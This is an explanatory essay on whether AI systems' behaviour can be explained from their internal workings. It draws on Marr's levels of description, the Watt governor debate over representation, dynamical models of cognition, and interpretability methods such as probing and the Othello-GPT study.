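# Process, representation and mechanism: can an AI system's thinking be explained from its internal workings?

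## What does it mean to explain a machine's behaviour from the inside?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the steps the network will use to reach an answer, so nobody can find the reason for a particular answer by reading the program. Researchers therefore examine the inside of the trained network, much as physiologists examine an organ.

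How far that search can get depends partly on two older disputes in the philosophy of cognitive science. The first is about whether thinking is a process that unfolds in time or the handling of internal representations, which are states inside a system that stand for things outside it. The second is about whether even a complete description of a system's internal mechanism explains what the system does and why. These disputes are independent, though they are easily mistaken for a single dispute with processes on one side and parts and representations on the other. A person can hold that thinking is a process with no representations in it and still expect to explain it by its mechanism.

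### A chip that reports even numbers

Suppose a city lets only cars with even number plates into the centre on smoggy days. A small chip at the barrier receives each plate number in binary, one digit per wire, with about 5 volts for a 1 and about 0 volts for a 0. If the number is even, the chip outputs 5 volts and the barrier goes up. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1 (six is 110, seven is 111), so the chip needs only an inverter, a logic gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, on the wire carrying the last digit. The other wires are not connected to the output.

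When car number 7 arrives, the barrier stays down. An engineer with a voltmeter can explain this by saying that 5 volts on the last wire switched on the transistor that connects the output to ground and switched off the one that connects it to the power supply. Someone with the circuit diagram can say that the gate inverted a 1. The traffic warden can say that seven is odd and the barrier opens only for even numbers. All three explanations are correct. They belong to different levels of description, which means they describe the same event in different amounts of detail.

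*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the neuroscientist David Marr's book on vision (1982), sets out the best-known scheme of such levels, using a cash register as an example. The top level covers what the device computes and why. A register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the bill stays the same if they reorder the goods or pay for them in two piles, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together these rules define addition. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and which algorithm it uses to add them. The bottom level covers what physically carries out the algorithm. Very different physical systems can do this. A child who adds on paper, carrying digits from right to left, may follow the same algorithm as the register, and two programmers once built a working tic-tac-toe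 machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

For the chip, the task is to report whether a number is even (because of the traffic rule), the algorithm is to invert the last binary digit, and the physical realisation is a pair of transistors. The same task could require a quite different algorithm if the number were represented differently. Marr stressed that any representation makes some facts easy to read off and others less obvious. If the plate number were written in base three, its last digit would no longer show whether it was even. Every power of three is odd, so the number is even exactly when its digits add up to an even number, and a base-three chip would have to read every digit.

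Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, some phenomena can be explained mainly at one level. The afterimage from a glance at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical machinery. The Necker cube, however, is a line drawing that flips between two ways of seeing it in depth. Marr granted that a network of nerve cells with two stable states must be part of the explanation, but thought few people would accept an account that left out the two solid shapes the drawing fits.

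### Substrate, mechanism, representation and process

A system's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as transistors or nerve cells. A recording of the voltage at every point on a chip, nanosecond by nanosecond, would trace the substrate and leave out nothing electrical, but it would not show which voltages mattered. For a single logic gate, a person can work that out by looking at the recording. Marr doubted that anyone could do so for an ordinary computer by probing one element after another, and neuroscientists have since tried something similar on a real microprocessor.

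A mechanism includes only some of this. According to the shared definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. Only what is relevant to the phenomenon counts, so the chip's idle wires belong to its substrate but not to its mechanism. Philosophers of this school require some internal detail but deny that more detail always makes an explanation better. The parts need not be tiny. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. The inverter is a part in the account of the barrier, and the inverter's own workings are explained by a smaller mechanism with two transistors as its parts. The two accounts are equally mechanistic. Unlike the voltage recording,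 both show which parts do what and how they jointly bring about the phenomenon.

Interpretability researchers use the word "mechanism" more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whatever organisation of a model's internal numbers, or of the operations on them, produces a given behaviour. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" yet.

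A representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses that way, and that can be wrong. The voltage on the chip's last wire is a modest example. It stands for the last digit of the plate number, the gate operates on it accordingly, and if the wire sticks at 5 volts, the chip will wrongly treat even plates as odd. Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation (here the voltage) from its content (here that the digit is a 1), since researchers often use "feature" for both. Locating the vehicle in a network is a separate task from identifying its content.

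A process account explains behaviour by how a system's state changes over time, without appeal to what its states stand for. It usually takes the form of a dynamical system, in which the present state and the inputs fix, by a rule, how the state changes next; the Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine, is the favourite example. The chip has a process account as well. Its output wire takes a moment to charge or drain, and the voltage V on it roughly follows

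dV/dt = (T − V) / τ

where T is 5 volts while the last wire is low and 0 while it is high, and τ is a constant that depends on the transistors' resistance and on how much charge the wire can hold. The equation is enough to work out when the barrier will get its signal, and digits and evenness never come into it. Yet T and τ refer to definite parts of the chip and to what those parts do. Whoever prefers this account has given up representations and kept the mechanism.

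Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, found the same combination in two well-known examples of real research, one about infants who keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place and one about a simulated agent that tells objects apart. Zednik concluded that both describe the working parts of a mechanism, although philosophers had mostly assumed that dynamical explanations work by bringing behaviour under a law, as Newton did with the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows mechanisms to contain feedback loops and to run as processes from input to output. David Kaplan, in *Moving parts*, treats the mathematics of dynamics as a good way to describe what a mechanism's parts do over time. Russell Meyer (2018), in *The Nonmechanistic Option*, disagrees, arguing that a dynamical model can explain without referring to a mechanism, provided it passes the tests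 philosophers apply to other causal explanations.

People who emphasise process therefore disagree about whether the mechanism explains a system's behaviour, and so do people who emphasise representation. Most interpretability researchers look for representations and expect the mechanism to explain it. But Marr, whose theory of vision is full of representations, thought that studying nerve cells alone could not explain sight, just as studying feathers alone could not explain flight to someone who didn't first understand aerodynamics.

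### How a language model produces text

A language model is much bigger than the chip, but we can follow a single pass through it. The model's software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token then gets a list of numbers, its embedding, which training has shaped to reflect the token's possible meanings. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information between positions in the text, so the list for "bat" may stop reflecting the animal if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then reworks the list at each position separately. After the last layer,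 the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

The network uses two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. The network computes the activations while handling a particular input. In the chip, the weights correspond to the wiring and the activations to the voltages on the wires when car number 7 drives up.

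Researchers call the running list at each text position the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it. In a simplified version of the notation that Barez and colleagues use, the stream h after layer n is

h(n) = h(n−1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

where the last two terms are the outputs of that layer's two steps. The stream is therefore a sum that begins with the embedding and grows by two terms per layer, and researchers can take the sum apart again to see what each component contributed.

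Interpretability researchers study a model's activations rather than the transistors it runs on. The same weights can produce nearly the same activations on different makes of chip, so this research already abstracts away from the hardware. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to language models and put weights and artificial neurons at the bottom level, where his cash register had wires and transistors. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines the bottom level broadly enough to cover software as well as physical media. A critic who objects that nobody will find a thought by tracing transistors is therefore right about transistors, but the objection doesn't apply to interpretability. Keller and Eisenmann themselves observe that logic gates follow simple rules, that the software spells out every matrix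 multiplication, and that the models' behaviour still surprises people who know all this.

The same difficulty arises at the level of activations, where a printout of every value is about as helpful as a log of voltages. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that, without some interpretation, one can only name the embeddings as the representations and the whole pass through the network as the algorithm. That description fits every such model, so it cannot explain what any particular one has learned. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable property, and for circuits, which are connected sets of features or components that carry out one piece of a computation.

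One can also view the model as a process whose state is the text so far. Each round adds one token to that state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) suggests that when computation extends over time, the mechanism itself may be a trajectory through a space of possible states.

### Predicting, controlling and explaining

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that a good account of a network's internal organisation lets experts predict its behaviour in new situations and control it. That is a large part of the field's appeal, but it is also possible to predict or control a network's behaviour without explaining it.

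A falling barometer predicts a storm and does not explain it. A less obvious case is a model of finger movement that Zednik discusses. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either mirror-symmetric or parallel, like windscreen wipers. When they speed up, the parallel pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into the mirror-symmetric one. One equation for the phase difference φ between the fingers captures this:

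dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a shrinks as the movement gets faster, and the parallel pattern stops being stable once the ratio falls below 0.25. The model also predicts that the fingers will not switch back when the person slows down. But every term in the model refers to the visible movement, and the equation does not indicate why fingers follow it or when they would stop. Critics therefore call it a mere description. Its defenders reply that it is more than a description because it holds for cases nobody has yet observed.

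We can also predict a system's behaviour from its task alone. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so we would expect them to do better when the right answer is common text, even where that ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The training task can account for this gap, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside the model when the answer is 29.

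Soldering the chip's output to the power supply would give complete control of the barrier, which would open for every car, but no insight into evenness. Interpretability researchers practise a subtler form of control called steering, in which they add a multiple of a fixed vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards refusing requests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that such an experiment identifies a way to change the behaviour, but denies that it shows the model has an internal variable for refusal that produces the behaviour in ordinary use. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may also work.

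Information can be readable from a network without affecting what the network does. If the chip had a second gate that copied the last digit to a pad with nothing attached, a meter on the pad would distinguish odd from even perfectly, but changing the pad's voltage would never move the barrier. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that in language models a probe, a small model trained to read a given fact off the activations, may succeed although the fact has no influence on what the larger model does. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that researchers can find a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, in part because other components may take over when they disable one.

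An explanation adds an understanding of why a regularity holds, and so some idea of where it would fail. Someone who knows about the inverter can foresee that the chip will go wrong if a repairman reverses the wires, which someone with only a long record of correct answers could not foresee.

Kästner and Crook describe a case in which researchers reached this kind of understanding of part of a neural network. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced the connections back through the five earliest layers, a circuit of some 50,000 parameters that no programmer had specified. A few sentences were enough to describe how the circuit works. Detectors for simple edges feed detectors for short lines, and these combine into detectors for curves. One of the researchers then built a curve detector from that description,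 setting the weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. A wrong description would probably have failed that test, though curves are among the simplest features such a network detects.

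## Could thinking be a process that uses no representations?

In 1995, most cognitive scientists took the mind to be a kind of computer. They reasoned that because behaviour has to fit the world outside the head, the head must contain representations of that world, and thinking must consist of operations on them. That year, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, to argue that this does not follow. Nobody supposes that a governor thinks, but its job seems to call for calculation with representations, and in van Gelder's view it does that job without any.

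### Two ways to steady a steam engine

A steam engine that drives a mill has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed, even though the fire under the boiler burns unevenly and workers keep connecting and disconnecting machines. A valve controls the speed by letting in more or less steam, and something has to adjust that valve.

One solution is a computational governor, which van Gelder imagined for contrast. William Bechtel quotes the procedure in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The device measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two match, it measures again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Van Gelder thought four properties of this device usually occur together. It has representations (numbers for speed and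 pressure), it computes with them, it works through its steps in a repeating sequence, and it consists of parts with separate tasks.

James Watt's governor, which borrowed a technique from windmills, has no such procedure. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The following equation describes the arms:

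θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing. The engine's speed is ω, in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians), and n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, so the spindle turns at nω. The acceleration due to gravity is g, or 9.81 metres per second squared, l is the length of an arm, and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term pushes the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third resists their motion.

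Suppose the spindle turns as fast as the engine (n = 1) and the arms are 0.3 metres long. When the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, which leaves cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). At an engine speed of 7 radians per second, the cosine is 0.667 and the angle is about 48°. At 8 radians per second, the angle is about 59°. Below about 5.7 radians per second, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, so the arms hang straight down.

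The angle matches the speed only after the arms have settled. Suppose the valve is disconnected and the engine jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second and stays there. For a moment the arms are still at 48°, so anyone who worked out the speed from their angle would get 7. Then the arms swing outwards. If there is hardly any friction, they overshoot 59°, the settled angle for the new speed, and nearly reach 69°, which would normally correspond to 9.6 radians per second. With a lot of friction they rise slowly, and the speed worked out from their angle is too low until they settle.

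The behaviour is even more complicated when the valve is connected, because the arms change the engine's speed as they move, and that speed in turn moves the arms. The equation above treats ω as fixed, so it shows only where the arms would go if the engine kept its present speed. To describe the whole device, we need a second equation for how ω changes with the opening of the valve, which depends on θ. The two equations have to be solved together. Van Gelder gave the second only in outline, because its details depend on the engine and its load.

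### Why van Gelder saw no representation

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, although this is the obvious explanation of why the governor works. He accepted a fairly ordinary idea of representation, in which a state of a system stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it, and he gave four reasons for thinking that the arms don't fit this idea.

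The usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests that the concept isn't needed to explain how it works. Even a perfect correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation of the speed. A suntan correlates with hours spent in the sun, but it does not stand in for those hours in any later process in the skin. Van Gelder also denied that angle and speed properly correlate, since they match only at equilibrium and the governor does its work when the engine is away from equilibrium.

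Van Gelder thought the deepest reason to deny that Watt's governor uses representations was that the angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other. The computational governor takes a reading, then acts on it, and keeps the number in memory between readings. In Watt's governor, the valve moves as the arms move, so there is no gap between registering the speed and responding to it. He concluded that representation was "the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for so close a relationship, and that the mathematics of dynamical systems was the right one.

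Bechtel disputes all four points, starting from much the same idea that a representation stands in for something else. On his account, a representation involves what it is about, the state that carries the information, and a user that relies on that state. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the angle of the arms, and the valve. Each works on a different physical principle: steam pressure and the load determine the speed, centrifugal force determines the angle, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt needed something to turn speed into a form the valve could use. Bechtel suggests that if engineers seldom mention this, it is because the device is so simple that they see it at a glance, and that one would point it out first to somebody who did not understand the governor.

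Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't sufficient, which is why his account includes a user of the representation, but he doesn't think correlation is necessary either. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating to the system that uses it. An alarm built to detect radiation leaks represents a leak when it rings, even if no leak ever happens. An angle that lags behind the speed can therefore still represent the speed, though slightly inaccurately. Bechtel also sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another while the two influence each other.

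That last reply seems right. A nurse who adjusts a drip according to a blood pressure reading changes the patient's blood pressure, but the monitor still measures it. The same would be true if the adjustment were continuous and automatic. The reply about lag is less satisfying. If an arm at 48° is in error whenever the engine is running at 8 radians per second, then a governor in perfect working order is in error almost all the time it is doing anything useful. One can accept that, as Bechtel does, but "error" then has a weaker meaning than usual.

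Another worry is that descriptions like this are too easy to produce. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) describes the Watt governor in terms of active inference, a theory on which living things act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. With suitable definitions, the governor counts as a device that predicts its engine's behaviour. As the title suggests, such predictions may belong to the observer's description rather than to the governor. If the mathematics of prediction fits a governor, then its fit to a brain cannot by itself establish that the brain contains predictions.

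### From the governor to the mind

Even if van Gelder was right about the governor, it would take much more to show that the same is true of people. His more general claim, which he set out in 1998 and called the dynamical hypothesis, is that every kind of cognitive performance in people and other animals is the behaviour of a quantitative system, and that science can and should use the mathematics of dynamics to understand it. A system is quantitative, in this sense, if the distances between its states affect what it does next. A governor arm at 50° will behave almost exactly like one at 51°. In a digital computer, by contrast, the symbol A is no nearer to B than to Z unless a program makes it so. Timing matters too. A sum worked out at half the speed gives the same answer, but a governor that reacted at half the speed would regulate the engine differently and might not steady it at all.

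Critics objected that the hypothesis was trivial, since every computer is also an electrical circuit whose voltages change continuously. Van Gelder answered that it concerns the highest level at which a performance has a causal explanation. A laptop that calculates someone's tax has continuously changing voltages, but its program explains why it arrives at that amount. According to the hypothesis, no such program explains human thinking. Some critics thought nobody could test this without a method for finding the right level. Van Gelder compared it to the hypothesis that natural selection produced all biological complexity, which also makes few predictions of its own and is judged by the explanations that biologists end up accepting.

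Someone can accept the dynamical hypothesis and still believe that people think with representations. Van Gelder wrote in 1998 that most dynamical models of cognition contain representations, for instance as attractors, the states towards which a system settles. Only a small but influential group of researchers, he wrote, did without them. He also restricted the hypothesis to natural agents and took no position on whether a digital computer could think.

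Chris Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, saw van Gelder's flexibility about what counts as a representation as a weakness. Van Gelder had described representation and computation as parts of one package, and had recommended the governor because it had neither. Eliasmith asked why the governor's arm should not count as a representation too, once van Gelder had admitted that trajectories and attractors could be representations.

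Eliasmith mainly objected to using the governor as a model of the mind. Van Gelder had suggested that cognitive systems may resemble the governor more than they resemble a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Because a Turing machine is a mathematical object, mathematicians could prove it equivalent to the other members of a precisely defined class. Nothing comparable determines which other systems are relevantly similar to the governor, a physical device. Van Gelder also did not mean the governor to be a building block for minds, as artificial neurons are for networks. It can therefore serve only as an analogy, and Eliasmith thought researchers could learn nothing new from it, because those who worked with neural networks already held that different kinds of systems can do the same task and that brains may be dynamical.

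Eliasmith agrees with van Gelder, against Bechtel, that the governor has no representations, but denies that anything follows about people. This seems to me the more damaging criticism, because it holds whether or not the governor's arms represent anything.

The best-developed model that van Gelder cited also does not fit well with a rejection of computation. In Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's model of decision-making, a person weighs possible gains and losses while their attention shifts among them, so the appeal of each option fluctuates. A preference builds up from these fluctuations, and the person acts when it crosses a threshold. Because the model describes change over time, it covers how long people take to decide as well as what they choose. Van Gelder's favourite version concerned eating, with linked equations for motivation, preference, consumption and movement towards the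 food. The model is clearly dynamical, but, as Eliasmith points out, Busemeyer and Townsend themselves describe it as computational and assume that nerve cells carry out the computations. Its quantities also stand for things, such as how much a person currently wants an option.

### What does talk of representation add?

In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Anthony Chemero (2000) separated two claims that opponents of representation had tended to conflate: that cognitive systems contain no representations, and that our best explanations of those systems need not mention any. Chemero defined representation by function, much as Bechtel does, and applied the definition to several models that had inspired these opponents. Chemero concluded that the first claim is probably false, but argued that the second might still be true.

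Someone who has the two equations for the governor and its engine can calculate every movement of the arms, the valve and the flywheel. Even if we agree that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, defenders of representation still have to explain what this tells us that the equations don't.

One answer is that we know what the arms are for, and so what could replace them. An engineer could take out the spindle and fit an electrical speed sensor with a motor on the valve. The equation for θ would no longer apply, but the new device would steady the engine for the same reason as the old one, because something that varies with the speed controls the steam. Describing both devices as representing speed captures what they have in common. It also lets us identify faults. If the linkage bends so that the valve closes too soon, the equations still describe the governor accurately once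 one number is changed, but they don't show that it is defective.

Describing a steam engine in terms of representations is only a modest gain, and an opponent could say that "control signal" would do as well. The gain should be larger where nobody has the equations, or where there are too many for anyone to follow. Chemero's paper discusses a similar dispute in early twentieth-century physics, in which Ernst Mach thought physics could do without atoms and Ludwig Boltzmann defended them. Physicists came to accept atoms largely because the idea led them to measurements that nobody would otherwise have thought of making. The use of representations can be justified in the same way, and researchers can test for them in trained neural networks by changing an internal state and observing whether behaviour changes accordingly.

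### Things that are not there

The governor is always attached to the engine it controls, but some tasks concern things that are absent or abstract. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that these tasks are the hard cases for opponents of representation. A person planning a journey for next spring has to take account of trains that have not yet run. Someone picking out everything in a shop that would make a suitable wedding present has to respond in the same way to objects with no obvious physical property in common. Continuous contact with the trains, or with suitability, cannot guide what these people do, so it seems that something inside them must stand in for those things. Bechtel cites this argument with sympathy, but adds that opponents of representation have helped by making researchers ask, case by case, whether a task really requires such high-level representations, since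 many tasks that seem to require them may not.

Randall Beer and Paul Williams tackled a small task of this kind in a study published in 2015. Their agent was a simulated creature that could move from side to side while circles fell towards it one after another. It had to catch the second circle or avoid it, depending on which of the two was larger. By then the first circle had gone, and "larger than the last one" is a relation that no single circle displays. The agent's nervous system was a small network in which every unit obeyed an equation of the form

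τᵢ yᵢ′ = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

where yᵢ is the state of unit i and yᵢ′ its rate of change, τᵢ determines how sluggish the unit is, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j, bⱼ is a fixed offset, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Iᵢ is the input from the sensors. Nobody chose these numbers by hand. Beer and Williams used simulated evolution, in which a program keeps the networks that score best, varies them slightly and tests them again. The method leaves open how the agent will solve the task, and in particular whether it will use anything like a representation.

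They then explained the same agent in two ways. In one analysis, they used information theory to track the information the agent's state carried about the circles at each moment. For example, if the first circle can have two equally likely sizes and a unit's state always differs between them, that unit carries one bit of information about size. The analysis traced how information about the two circles flowed through the agent and combined into a decision.

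The other analysis used dynamics and did not mention information. Beer and Williams held the input fixed in their calculations, much as the arm equation holds the engine's speed fixed, and found the states towards which the network would then settle. As a circle falls, the input changes and these resting points move. The network's state moves towards them but does not necessarily reach them. Its response to the second circle depends on where the first one left it and on how long the second one acts on it. They could thus explain the decision by the geometry of the possible states and the timing of the agent's movement through them.

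The two explanations are compatible. Imagine many trials in which different first circles send the network along different paths. The network's state carries information about the first circle only as long as those paths stay apart. The information therefore depends on the whole set of paths, and the dynamics explains why they stay apart or merge.

By Bechtel's test, the agent probably has a representation of the first circle, because something left over from that circle guides its response to the next one. An opponent could reply that the dynamical explanation is complete without the term "representation". The study does weaken the argument from absent things, since it shows that a continuous system can compare a present object with an absent one without stored symbols or a list of steps. But the system does so by retaining a trace of the absent object, which is roughly what Clark and Toribio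 said it would have to do. The study also involved only a single agent making one simple comparison, and planning a journey would be much more demanding.

### Process philosophy

Some philosophers think the whole argument starts from a mistaken assumption. Process philosophy is the view that the world consists fundamentally of activities, and that stable things are patterns within them, as a whirlpool is a pattern in moving water. Mark Bickhard has spent much of his career applying this view to the mind. He accepts that there are representations but denies that they are items that carry content the way a label does.

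His objection to the label picture is that a code depends on meanings people already understand. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know what S is. If every brain state got its meaning this way, each would need someone who already understood what it stood for, and understanding could never begin.

Bickhard begins with systems that must stay active to exist. A candle flame melts its own wax and draws in its own air, so it helps maintain the conditions it depends on. A bacterium can also change what it does. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and tumbles in a random direction when the concentration falls. Swimming on is appropriate only if it leads to food, which it may not do. The same bacterium will swim towards saccharin, which does not feed it. Bickhard considers this the simplest form of representation, an anticipation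 of how an interaction will turn out, which may be mistaken. The anticipation is part of an ongoing activity, and a mistake matters to the bacterium itself.

When the governor's linkage bends, the engine runs badly for the mill owner, but the governor's own existence is not at risk. By Bickhard's standard, the governor would therefore have no representations of its own, though its designer and users could still treat the arm as a sign of speed. A language model would also fail this standard, because it continues to exist whether its answers are right or wrong. Millikan's account, in which function comes from a history of selection, is easier for a model to satisfy, since training keeps the weights that predict text successfully. Choosing between these accounts requires deciding what makes a state capable of being wrong, and measurements inside the model will not settle that alone.

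Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) apply process philosophy to AI and language. Suppose someone at dinner begins "could you pass me the" and a neighbour says "salt?" while already reaching for it. The two have produced one request between them, and it is hard to say that either had the whole of it in mind first. On a process view, such cases are typical. People make meaning together as they talk, and a transcript is a trace of that activity. Language models learn largely from such traces, and it is disputed whether that is enough to learn the activity itself.

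### Dynamics and computation together

The governor led some people to think that dynamics and computation are rivals, but whether they seem so depends on which devices one considers. Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that the rejection of computation relies too heavily on intuitions about simple devices like the governor, and proposes the MONIAC as a better comparison. The economist Bill Phillips built this machine in 1949 to model a national economy with coloured water. Flows through its pipes stood for spending and taxes, and levels in its tanks stood for stocks of money. As in the governor, all the parts influenced one another continuously, and the machine followed no list of steps. But it was a computer, and its users read answers off it. Van Gelder accepted in 1998 that dynamical systems can compute, and objected only to the idea that minds are digital computers.

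Digital machines do have an advantage, though, in tasks such as checking whether the brackets in a formula match. Suppose a device does this with a continuous voltage. It starts with 5 volts on a wire, halves the voltage at every opening bracket and doubles it at every closing one. If the voltage never rises above 5 and ends at 5, the brackets match. In theory this works for any formula. But after twenty opening brackets in a row, the wire carries about five millionths of a volt, and the device has to distinguish this from half as much, so a little electrical noise will ruin the count. Van Gelder answered this kind of objection by arguing that human thinking is unreliable too, and that a model which fails where people fail may be the better model of people. Most readers do get confused by "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran off", where only three nouns come before the first verb.

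A continuous system can also resist noise by settling into a few well-separated states. For example, if the input to the inverter in the number-plate chip drifts from 5 volts to 4.8, the output still goes to almost exactly 0. The transistors' dynamics make it possible to describe the wire as carrying a 1 or a 0. Researchers have built artificial neural networks on the same principle, and the patterns these networks settle into serve as the symbols and rules of a small grammar.

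Language models also combine continuous and discrete steps. Within a single pass, the activations are quantities, and small differences between them can matter. But each pass ends in the choice of a single token, and the next pass is the same whether that token was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives. Researchers can therefore study the same model's processing as a path through a space of numbers or as a sequence of operations on symbols, without committing to a view about whether its states represent anything.

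## Do language models contain representations that guide what they do?

Whether a language model's states represent anything depends on what counts as a representation, and machine-learning researchers tend to use the word for almost any numbers between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's 2017 complaint that the representational theory of mind was turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". A useful definition has to exclude things like the power supply of the number-plate chip, which is causally relevant to everything the chip does but doesn't stand for anything about the cars.

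### Information, use and error

Under a stricter definition, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, later computation uses the information, and the state can be wrong about it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes criteria like these for language models and experiments to check them.

A state R carries information about a fact z if knowing R reduces uncertainty about z. Information theory measures the reduction as

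I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. If half of all number plates are odd, a person who has not seen the car faces one bit of uncertainty about its last binary digit. An accurate voltage on the chip's last wire removes all of it. If the plate reader gets one digit in ten wrong, the voltage removes only about 0.53 bits, but it still carries information.

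Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A suntan carries some information about hours spent in the sun, but it doesn't represent them. Information also runs equally in both directions. When a chip reads a number plate, an engineer could learn as much about the chip's voltage from the digit on the plate as about the digit from the voltage, but the plate doesn't represent the chip.

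Requiring that a representation be used rules out such cases. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, a representation has a relation to the world that a system can exploit, such as a correlation or the correspondence between a map and a city, and it takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a visitor who navigates by it relies only on what it shows about the streets. If the visitor uses the map to mop up spilled milk, it has an effect, but that effect doesn't depend on what the map shows.

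The requirement that a representation can be mistaken is the hardest to pin down. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recalls a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "dog, or horse in bad light" and could never be mistaken. Shea, like Millikan, answers that a state stands for what it has the function of tracking. Shea also allows that learning can supply such a function, so a language model could acquire one in training.

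Yetman sets no separate condition for error and instead requires the state to help produce robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Someone who always holds a map upside down reliably gets lost, but still has a map. But the possibility of error is worth keeping as a test, because researchers can make a state false on purpose and see whether the model acts as if it were true.

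### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe that reads a fact off a network's activations tests only whether they contain that information, and its success is often unsurprising. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that if every prompt produces different activations, anything that can be extracted from the prompt can also be extracted from the activations. For example, if a prompt contains the number 91, a powerful enough probe could recover the number from the activations, find its factors and classify it as not prime, even if the model had never computed whether it was prime.

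Researchers can guard against this by keeping their probes simple, but some risk of coincidence remains. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between their activations and the property a researcher is looking for.

The classic case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any enemy discs trapped between the new disc and another of the same colour. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3, without being given the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified roughly 2 per cent of squares, whereas similar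 probes on a network with random weights misclassified about a quarter.

So the activations carried information about the board. But the list of moves already determines the position, and a flexible probe might have partly reconstructed it from them. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, for instance one with a single disc turned over, and let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. This showed that the network was using the board state in its activations, even when that state no longer matched the game, which the probe alone could not show.

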